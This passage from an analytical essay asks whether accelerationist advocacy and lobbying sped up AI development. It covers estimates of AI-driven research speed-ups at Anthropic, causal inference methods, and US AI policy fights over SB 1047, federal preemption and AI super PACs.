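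Writing eight times as much code yields much less than eight times as much research, and Anthropic itself says the figure overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that it still implies researchers are more than twice as productive, if each line is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and one of its earlier studies found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

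Making researchers faster doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need chips. Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive in early 2026. Todd reckons that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

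Cotra works backwards from METR's result to ask how much faster the researchers must have become. Let a be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and t the growth rate of training compute, so that effective compute grows at a rate of a + t. If its growth doubles while t stays the same, efficiency has to grow at

2(a + t) − t = 2a + t,

which is 2 + t/a times its old rate. Cotra puts this at 2.5 to 3 times on reasonable assumptions, which would mean that compute had been contributing between half as much as efficiency and the same amount. The industry-wide trends given earlier would make it about 3.6.

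Cotra widens her range for the gain in efficiency growth to between two and three times, to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. She then assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally. With compute for experiments growing no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that gain, or four to nine times. Her final guess is that labour has to speed up about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

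Cotra's figure of ten is close to the staff's own figure of 12, and she thinks the agreement is surprisingly good. The agreement would be more reassuring if the polls were better evidence. Her calculation also assumes that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed, and a smaller speed-up would imply a much smaller gain for researchers.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI models can speed up the research that produces the next ones. If this loop were strong enough, progress could keep accelerating without more chips or staff, and advocates' efforts to attract money and talent would matter much less. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and work out when it would happen.

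They express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. In their baseline model the acceleration sustains itself if

s + (r × k) > 1.

Here, s is the effect of past efficiency improvements on the rate of new ones, k is the effect of efficiency on AI capability, and r is the effect of capability on the rate of new improvements. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, s is well below 1 because new ideas get harder to find, so the loop through AI, r × k, has to make up the difference between s and 1.

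Using the ECI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each extra point of capability makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared has been about 9 per cent. These gains compound, so ten points would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent each, and about four times as productive at 15 per cent. They conclude that AI has not reached a self-sustaining acceleration, but that the gain per point has been rising and could cross the threshold soon.

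The paper was finished in September 2026, before METR published its assessment, and its lead author works at METR. The results are compatible because AI can speed up Anthropic's research a great deal while the company still needs more chips and people every year to maintain the faster rate. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

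If Cunningham and colleagues are right, money and chips still matter, and persuasion can still affect the pace of AI through them. The loop would also amplify any earlier effect of advocacy. If advocates had helped bring a useful coding model forward by a month, the model would also have started helping with research earlier.

### Investment depends on belief

A baseline built from these inputs has a weakness, because persuasion can affect the inputs themselves. Companies order chips and sign electricity contracts years before the customers arrive, based on what executives and investors expect AI to become. If advocates have raised those expectations, the growth in compute already includes the extra data centres built as a result, and treating all of that growth as underlying momentum would misattribute the advocates' effect.

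The long, steady rise in training compute is some evidence against a large effect of this kind, since a wave of new believers after 2022 should have made it steeper. But a steady growth rate costs more to maintain every year. If the price of computation stayed the same, quadrupling the compute would add $30 million to the cost of a $10 million training run and $3 billion to that of a $1 billion run. Companies therefore needed more and more investors to believe in AI just to stay on trend, and the trend can't show whether those investors were responding to manifestos or to sales figures.

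Sales have probably become more important to AI's growth. A company that pays for its chips out of revenue depends less on investors' beliefs about the distant future, so persuasion could contribute most to that growth in the years before the revenue arrived.

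## Why is one cause hard to isolate in a technology race?

Advocates may have helped raise some of the additional money invested in AI. Their contribution is hard to isolate because a breakthrough in AI produces investment and enthusiasm at the same time.

Suppose a company releases a much better model. Investors see that customers will pay for it, so they put more money into AI. The same release excites people who then argue that AI should advance faster, and their arguments may persuade investors to add a little more. The money buys chips and pays researchers, who produce the next improvement. That improvement brings in more customers and enthusiasts.

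A breakthrough increases both investment in AI and enthusiasm for it. Enthusiasm may also increase investment, which leads to progress and then to more enthusiasm. The dispute about whether persuasion speeds up AI is about whether enthusiasm increases investment, and that effect is hard to isolate because a breakthrough increases both. Lobbying works through the law, but its effect is hard to isolate for a similar reason, since a breakthrough also gives companies more reason to lobby.

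### Five units that look like a hundred

In an invented example, yearly investment in AI rises by 100 units after a breakthrough. Investors would have added 95 of them for commercial reasons alone, and they add the other 5 because enthusiasts persuaded them. An analyst who only compares investment before and after the enthusiasts appeared would credit them with all 100 units, twenty times their actual effect.

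More data of the same kind wouldn't isolate the effect of enthusiasm on investment. Suppose that after three breakthroughs of increasing size, enthusiasm rises by 10, 20 and 30 points on some survey while investment rises by 100, 200 and 300 units. A line fitted to these figures shows 10 units of investment for every point of enthusiasm. But if enthusiasm causes 5 per cent of each rise in investment, each point adds only half a unit.

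Without the breakthrough, all 100 units in the original example would disappear, because the enthusiasts would have had nothing to be excited about. Without the enthusiasts, 5 units would disappear. The two effects add up to 105, so the contributions of different causes need not sum to 100 per cent. Organised advocates may account for fewer than 5 units, since a breakthrough excites some people without any campaigning.

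Cunningham and colleagues draw similar diagrams for AI research and multiply the elasticities along a path to find its overall effect. The same method works for advocacy. Suppose advocacy raises enthusiasm, which raises investment, which raises computing power, which raises the rate of progress. If a 1 per cent rise at each step produced a 0.5 per cent rise at the next, 10 per cent more advocacy would make progress only about 0.6 per cent faster. The 0.5 is invented, but any path with several weak links has a small effect, and small effects are hard to detect in noisy measurements.

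Their models also include a loop in which AI's economic output pays for more computing power. If every unit of investment eventually brought in another 0.2 units through better products, the 100 units would grow to 125 and the enthusiasts' 5 units to 6.25. The enthusiasts' effect would be larger in absolute terms, but still 5 per cent of the total.

### Confounding and reverse causation

The breakthrough in the example is a confounder, a third factor that produces both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. The usual remedy is to compare cases in which the breakthrough was equally important but enthusiasm differed. That requires measuring the breakthrough's value to investors independently of their excitement. With ChatGPT this is close to impossible, because the excitement was largely a judgement of its value.

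An analyst can also correct for too much. To remove the effect of money, the analyst might compare periods with the same level of investment. But this would also remove any influence advocates had by raising money, so the analyst would find that advocacy made no difference even if it had made a large one.

In reverse causation, progress shapes opinions about AI rather than resulting from them, as happened twice with Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he joined the field in 2014 because the progress he had seen convinced him that AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives much faster progress since the summer as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Someone who noticed that calls for restraint were loudest when progress was fastest could wrongly conclude that the calls sped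 AI up.

Knowing whether enthusiasm or measured progress came first is of limited help in working out which caused the other. People inside AI companies use new models months before the public does, so they may become enthusiasts because of progress that public charts don't yet show. In the public record, their enthusiasm would then appear before the progress that caused it.

Short-term swings in opinion provide a little evidence about whether excitement speeds up AI development. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an earlier essay quoted on Lockwood's website, Amodei writes that every few months the public either decides that AI is hitting a wall or gets excited about a new breakthrough, while capabilities keep rising smoothly. If excitement quickly turned into progress, capabilities should swing too. But companies plan data centres over several years, which would smooth out the effect of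 changing moods. Amodei's observation is therefore evidence against a month-to-month effect, but hardly any evidence against a slower one.

### When removing one cause changes nothing

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether an outcome would have happened "but for" a person's act. The test fails when several causes were each enough to produce the outcome, a situation called overdetermination.

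Suppose two investors each offer to pay for the same data centre, and the company builds it. If either had withdrawn, the other would have paid, and the company would still have built it. By the but-for test, neither investor caused the data centre, even though it wouldn't exist if both had refused.

Asking about timing solves much of this problem. If the second investor would have needed four months to raise the money, the first brought the data centre forward by four months. This is a good reason to define Δ, the effect of advocacy, as a difference between dates.

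This fix doesn't work if both investors were ready to pay on the same day. Removing either one would then cause no delay, so their separate effects add up to zero months, even though removing both would cause a delay. The same may be true of accelerationists. Verdon, Andreessen and any single lobbying group may each have been replaceable, but adding up their separate effects wouldn't show what would have happened without all of them.

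### Rivals and the missing control group

An influence on one company also reaches its rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic can pull other companies towards safer practices more strongly when it leads, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues more bluntly that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race as well. Restraint can spread too. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always take more interest in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it.

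These spillovers can make a comparison between companies understate or overstate the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that accelerationist investors make company A 10 per cent faster, and company B speeds up by 8 per cent to keep up. Comparing the two would show an effect of only 2 per cent. Now suppose that A gains its 10 per cent by hiring B's researchers and buying the chips B wanted, which slows B by 10 per cent. The comparison would show an effect of 20 per cent, although the two companies together are no faster than before.

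Medical researchers avoid most of these problems by giving a drug to randomly chosen patients and withholding it from others. Nobody can do this with accelerationism, because it reached all the leading AI companies through the same websites and newspapers, and there is only one history of AI to observe.

AI's help with research is easier to test, since a company can choose at random which tasks its staff do with AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomised comparisons between people and AI, among other measurements. Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish how quickly their internal algorithmic efficiency grows and how they divide research spending between staff, data and computing power. This information would improve estimates of underlying momentum, but whatever it left unexplained could still have causes other than advocacy.

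### Designs that imitate an experiment

Economists have several ways of imitating an experiment with ordinary data, and each relies on conditions that AI mostly doesn't meet.

An event study measures what changes immediately after a dated event. It works best when the event is a surprise, the outcome responds quickly, and nothing else important happens at the same time. Andreessen's Manifesto has a clear publication date, but companies take many months to plan and train a model, and many other things affect the model before it is released. Share prices respond within minutes, but they reflect expected profits rather than the pace of AI.

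Even share prices are easy to misread. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Investors may have welcomed the delay, but index funds also had to buy the shares because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out. The announcement was also only partly news, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in a stock-market filing on 26 October.

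Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that the cause affected with the change in a group that it didn't. The estimate is

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀),

where A is the result for the affected group, B is the result for the comparison group, and 0 and 1 mean before and after. The estimate is reliable only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the cause, and if the cause didn't spill over from one group to the other. China is an obvious comparison, since e/acc and Andreessen mainly addressed Americans. But Chinese developers face American restrictions on buying chips, learn from American models, and may speed up because American companies have. Comparing American states could work for deployment, because their laws differ. It would reveal little about capabilities, because a company doesn't train a separate frontier model for each state.

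When no single case makes a good comparison, researchers can sometimes combine several, a method called synthetic control. They look for a weighted mix of unaffected cases that closely matched the affected one for years beforehand, then measure how far the two diverge afterward. This can work well with regions or countries, where there may be dozens of cases to choose from. But only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, and accelerationism reached all of them. Other technologies, such as batteries, are poor substitutes because their progress didn't resemble AI's even before 2022. The Manifesto also promotes technology in general, so it may have affected them too.

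Researchers can also look for an instrumental variable, something that changes the amount of advocacy but can affect AI progress only through advocacy. They would estimate advocacy's effect by dividing the variable's effect on progress by its effect on advocacy. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 is a possible candidate, because it may have given accelerationists a larger audience. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023. Either could have sped up progress without any help from accelerationist posts. A good instrument would have to be close to random and affect some AI developers but not others.

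### Looking for evidence of each step

Process tracing is more promising because it can work with a single case. Researchers set out the steps by which a cause is supposed to have produced an outcome, then look for the evidence each step should have left. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, says it can help with reverse causation, confounding and selection bias, which are hard to address with statistics alone.

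A hoop test checks for something that must be true if a claim is true. For example, if the Manifesto led a company to order more chips, the executives must have come across its arguments before they placed the order. The claim is wrong if they hadn't, but passing the test doesn't show that the Manifesto caused the order, because the executives will have come across many other arguments too.

In a smoking-gun test, researchers look for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. An example would be board minutes recording that the directors enlarged the order because the Manifesto had persuaded them. Such minutes would strongly support the claim, but their absence would barely weaken it, since boards rarely record reasons like that.

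Collier describes two other tests. A straw-in-the-wind test only slightly favours one explanation, as when an executive adds "e/acc" to an online profile. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others, although Collier warns that social scientists can rarely rule out an explanation with certainty.

Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014*, notes that this scheme draws informally on Bayesian logic. The odds that a claim is true change according to how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

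odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance if false).

The table below uses invented chances for each test and starts from a claim that is 50 per cent likely to be true.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Claim's probability if the evidence turns up | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
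| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

The political scientist Mahoney points out that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is considerable doubt about the evidence. For instance, executives sometimes have reasons to flatter an influential investor. If there were a 15 per cent chance, rather than 1 per cent, that they would praise the Manifesto without being persuaded by it, the smoking gun in the table would raise the claim's probability to only 57 per cent.

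Evidence for one cause also isn't necessarily evidence against another. In a note added in 2019, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. Even if the minutes showed that the board had also studied sales forecasts, the Manifesto could still have influenced the order.

Process tracing requires records that exist for only some claims about AI. Lawmakers leave drafts, amendments and records of meetings, so the method suits claims about lobbying. Companies keep most of their investment decisions private. Stock-market filings are a partial exception, and Tech Trenches notes that false statements in them carry legal risk. Anthropic warned in its filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", which is fairly good evidence that the company expects caution to slow it somewhat. But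 even with a complete set of documents, researchers might prove that advocates changed a decision without being able to show how many months of difference it made.

### Asking experts for the missing date

Researchers could also ask experts to estimate when today's best models would have appeared if nobody had campaigned for faster AI development since 2022. In a structured forecast, experts answer the same precise question separately, give a range as well as a best guess, and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

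Asking experts for estimates works best when they have answered similar questions accurately before. But nobody has such a record for counterfactual dates, because no one can check the answers. Many AI experts also work for the companies involved or have strong opinions about accelerationists.

People can misjudge even their own work. Software engineers, for example, overestimated how much AI helped them. METR also criticized a survey of how staff used a model, which Anthropic had cited in its February 2026 Risk Report. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. People would find it even harder to judge how events would have unfolded under different conditions.

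Forecasts are easier to check. Experts could predict how capable AI will be in a year if Congress passes a certain law, and how capable it will be if Congress doesn't, but only one of the two predictions can be tested. The predictions could also differ for reasons unrelated to the law's effects, because Congress may be more likely to pass the law after a frightening leap in capabilities.

### Judging laboratories by their leaders

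Comparing laboratories by how much their leaders say they want speed is only a rough test of whether accelerationist belief matters. If it does, laboratories run by enthusiasts should progress faster than those run by worriers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but METR found that Anthropic's own models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate. This contradicts the claim that a laboratory can progress quickly only if its leader believes in going as fast as possible. It also suggests that revenue, rivalry and better tools can produce rapid progress without that belief. But it doesn't show how much faster Anthropic or other laboratories might have progressed if their leaders had held that belief more strongly.

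The dates also weaken the comparison. The faster progress METR measured began around October 2025, almost a year before Amodei's September essay. In it, he says that proposals to slow AI made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for anyone to use the extra time well. Tech Trenches mentions an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down if every rival did the same, but the blog wrote about it only in June. For most of that year, Amodei was better known for warning about AI than for asking the industry to slow down.

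AI leaders' stated attitudes hardly differ. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's proposal. Their statements can also be a poor guide to what their companies do. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would slow deployment but leave the pace of development largely unchanged.

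Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. But Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, according to The Straits Times. The difference may show how much competition limits what he is willing to do alone, although he also said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. Two of the three steps in his September plan depend on coordination between companies or countries. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists domestic and foreign competition, profit, and resistance from President Trump as obstacles.

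The list of leading laboratories is also a biased sample. Amodei recalls asking himself, long before Anthropic existed, whether he should work on AI. He decided that a careful company could reduce the risk from the whole industry, and he thinks such a company has more influence when it leads. Others who worried about the same risk decided not to build AI, so they have no laboratories to compare. Suppose 20 worried people consider starting an AI company. Ten decide against it, eight build slowly and fall behind, and two build quickly. Only those two appear on a list of leading laboratories. Worry would seem to have no effect on speed, even if it stopped or slowed the other 18.

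Competition would make the comparison unreliable even if the sample were fair. The frontier advances when the first laboratory reaches a new capability, whichever laboratory that is. If Anthropic would have been first and its closest rival is g weeks behind, a delay of d weeks at Anthropic holds back the frontier by

min(d, g)

weeks, the smaller of the two numbers. Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Amodei calls this very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If the run produced its model six weeks late and a rival was two weeks behind, the frontier would move back by two weeks. If the rival was already ahead, it wouldn't move at all.

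The formula assumes that the rival keeps to its own schedule. If Anthropic slows down, the rival might slow down too, or it might speed up to take the lead. The effect of a more enthusiastic laboratory head is uncertain for the same reason. If he releases his laboratory's next model three months earlier but still finishes second, he speeds up the frontier only if the leading laboratory moves faster to stay ahead.

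## Did accelerationist lobbying change policy, and did policy change the pace?

An effect of accelerationism on the pace of AI should be easiest to find in policy, because lobbying leaves public records. Showing that effect requires evidence that the lobby changed what a government did, and that the government's decision changed how soon companies could build better models. A lobby that defeats a bill requiring little more than paperwork has changed policy but has hardly sped up development.

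The most prominent lobbyist is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), the firm has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups. Its campaigns count as organised advocacy of fast development, whatever the motive.

### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered only the largest and most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill came closer to regulating training than any other American measure of the period. Its text would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely before they started training it. According to the California State Assembly, developers would also have had to assess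 risks and put safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits. The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum penalty at 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30 per cent for later violations.

a16z fought the bill hard and in public. It launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, as Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported. Y Combinator lobbied against the bill too. a16z also hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece. Fortune (2024) later credited the firm with a "winning crusade".

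Many others wanted the same result, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. The blog Astral Codex Ten published an account of the fight that relied on anonymous supporters of the bill. They thought a16z ran the loudest and most dishonest campaign, but that it was one of several major players and perhaps not the one with the most political influence. They suspected that Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall election, mattered more. These sources strongly disliked a16z and had reason to exaggerate its role, which makes their doubts about its influence more credible.

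Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it regulated models by size instead of by how risky their uses were. In his veto message, reproduced in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten found this explanation hard to believe, since critics of the bill had mostly worried that it would reach small developers.

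Days before the veto, Newsom called the bill a rare kind where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). His remark is unusually direct evidence that persuasion could have tipped the decision, though it doesn't identify who did the persuading. Supporters, backed by Elon Musk and much of Hollywood, were calling too. Newsom had also shown a leaning of his own by twice vetoing bills that would have kept human drivers in heavy driverless trucks.

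The opposition as a whole probably caused the veto. The bill had passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, and Californians favoured it by 62 to 25 per cent in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, so it is hard to see who else would have stopped it. The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested to KQED that officials without technical knowledge may have deferred to the many people in industry who called the bill dangerous. If so, a16z was one vocal opponent among many, and the veto might have happened without it.

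California still got a law a year after the veto, when Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The opponents won a delay of about a year and a law without the vetoed bill's duties that applied before training.

### A White House that already agreed

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Biden's order had required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It didn't limit the size of a run or require developers to get permission, so revoking it removed a reporting requirement but changed little else about training.

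The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, about a week before Andreessen and Horowitz publicly endorsed Trump, although they may already have pressed for it privately.

The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 and recommended cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and exporting American AI technology. It also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks, which is not an accelerationist demand. Because these were only recommendations, any effect on AI companies depended on what agencies later did with them.

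a16z certainly had access by then. Aides told Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) that the firm was regularly the first outside call White House officials made when considering moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. But officials tend to call people they already agree with, so the calls could be a result of the policy as easily as a cause. It is more informative to look at cases where the two might disagree. In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks, officials were considering a rule that companies get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of new products. An administration that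 simply did what a16z wanted would not have got that far.

### Three attempts at preemption

Preemption means a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. It mattered more to the lobby because it would have overridden laws in California, New York and every other state at once.

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House included in its version of the 2025 budget bill. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both supported it, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

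The second came that autumn, when Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, put $10 million into a three-week campaign. Someone also leaked a draft executive order against state AI laws. Leicht, in *The Night Before Preemption*, read the draft as a way to frighten Congress into acting before the president did. If that was the plan, it failed, because Congress still had not passed a law when Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025.

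The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws. It also called for a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's list had stalled, as had related work at two other agencies. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, argued at the time that an executive order alone couldn't stop states from regulating AI. He runs a privacy group that opposes preemption, but events so far support his argument.

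In March 2026 the White House and House Republicans tried a third time to pass preemption, by adding it to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. By June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had a draft bill that would have put a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The lobby had first asked for no state rules, but the most promising bill now included federal rules that were in some ways tougher.

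Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, this makes Congress far less likely to preempt state AI laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard.

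This is the best test of whether the lobby can get a law passed, and the lobby failed for a year and a half despite White House support. The threats may still have discouraged some states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, withdrew an AI safety bill in 2026 and plans to bring it back. His withdrawal is consistent with federal pressure, but legislators withdraw bills for many reasons.

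### Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. It sought a single national framework of light regulation and planned to support candidates of either party who favoured one. Other backers included the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

The model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that a16z had also funded. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a crypto critic running for the Senate in California. Its ads were about subjects other than crypto, and she lost. A later Astral Codex Ten post explains how such spending might work even though nobody can prove that the ads caused her defeat. Other politicians who see what happened might decide that criticising the industry isn't worth the risk, so a super PAC could influence them without winning many races.

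By spring 2026, the group and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million. The money came from very few donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* found that the main committee raised $25 million in the first quarter, all of it from a16z and its two founders.

Leading the Future tried to make an example of Alex Bores, as the crypto industry had done with Katie Porter. Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him in the Democratic primary in June, while Public First, a rival network with backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*) and said he wanted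 to regulate the industry.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported won their seats, compared with 10 of the 17 that Public First supported. NDTV Profit published these figures while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Leading the Future, the accelerationist side, spent at least $54 million, less than the total of more than $63 million that Public First reported for itself.

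Leading the Future's 85 per cent success rate is weak evidence that its spending changed results, because many of the seats were safe. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated shortly before the election that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. To use invented odds, if 42 of the group's 48 candidates each had a 95 per cent chance of winning without help and the other six had even chances, about 43 of them (90 per cent) would be expected to win without its support. The group did take a risk in the South Carolina Senate race, where it spent more than $4 million on a Republican who lost.

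Helping candidates win also doesn't guarantee their votes on AI. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, wants federal guardrails. Meanwhile, Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat with Public First's help.

Grateful lawmakers could still help block bills. A bill needs the House, 60 votes in the Senate and usually the president's signature, so a determined minority can stop one fairly easily. But the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so nothing the winners do there can have affected the pace of AI up to now. Only the earlier threat could have, and the obvious place to look for its effect is in what the states did while they faced it.

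### What the states passed anyway

New York's RAISE Act is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that the threat worked. By summer 2025, a16z and Y Combinator were backing a campaign for a veto, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Leading the Future picked Bores as its first target in November, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act the following month. Leicht had thought it quite plausible that the attack on Bores would guarantee the signature.

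Hochul didn't sign the bill as the legislature had passed it, though. She insisted on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, removing a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The lobby didn't get the veto it wanted, but it may well have helped weaken the law. Its influence is again hard to separate from other causes, because Hochul could have wanted to match California for consistency, and companies with no interest in accelerationism wanted that too.

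Illinois has since passed its own law, SB 315, and California added more AI bills in 2026, so the lobby hasn't stopped states from legislating. It has more plausibly influenced what kind of laws they pass.

### Which decisions could have changed a training run?

Most of these measures would have done little to the building of frontier models, whichever way they had gone.

| Measure | Outcome | What it could have changed in frontier training |
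|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Possibly the start date of a run, while the developer prepared a safety protocol and shutdown controls |
| Biden's executive order | Trump revoked it in 2025 | Very little, since it required only reports |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Both became law | Very little, since they mainly require disclosure |
| Federal preemption | Congress hasn't passed it | Whatever state rules on development would have cost |
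| Government clearance before release | The administration considered it in 2026 | Release dates, and training only through lost revenue |
| Permits and power for data centres | Faster federal permits, but local limits | The amount of computing power in the United States |
| Chip sales to China | Approved, but none had shipped by May 2026 | The amount of computing power in China |

SB 1047 is the only blocked law on the list that would have applied before a training run began. It would also have covered the leading American companies together, so a rival couldn't easily have made up for one company's delay. But the bill set no limit on computing power, and a company could have reused its shutdown controls for the next model. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who wanted regulation, told KQED that lawmakers had watered the bill down and that its value was mainly symbolic.

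SB 53 provides a rough test of whether the weaker laws slow AI development. It took effect in January 2026, and the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic continued that year. Progress might have been even faster without the law, but development can clearly be very fast while companies are required to publish safety plans.

Newsom's veto, the revocation of Biden's order and everything else in the table came after April 2024, when Epoch AI says the acceleration began. These decisions therefore can't have caused it, although they could have helped it continue.

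Policy is more likely to have affected the pace of AI development through data centres, since they supply the computing power used in training. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for them. But Biden had ordered the defence and energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centres only six months earlier, and every large AI company wanted the same thing, so this was hardly an accelerationist idea. The federal government also controls only part of the process, and a faster permit is little use to a data centre that can't get electricity. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) reports that the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, who had welcomed data centres, froze new connections to the grid in August 2026, after requests had reached more than five times the grid's record peak demand.

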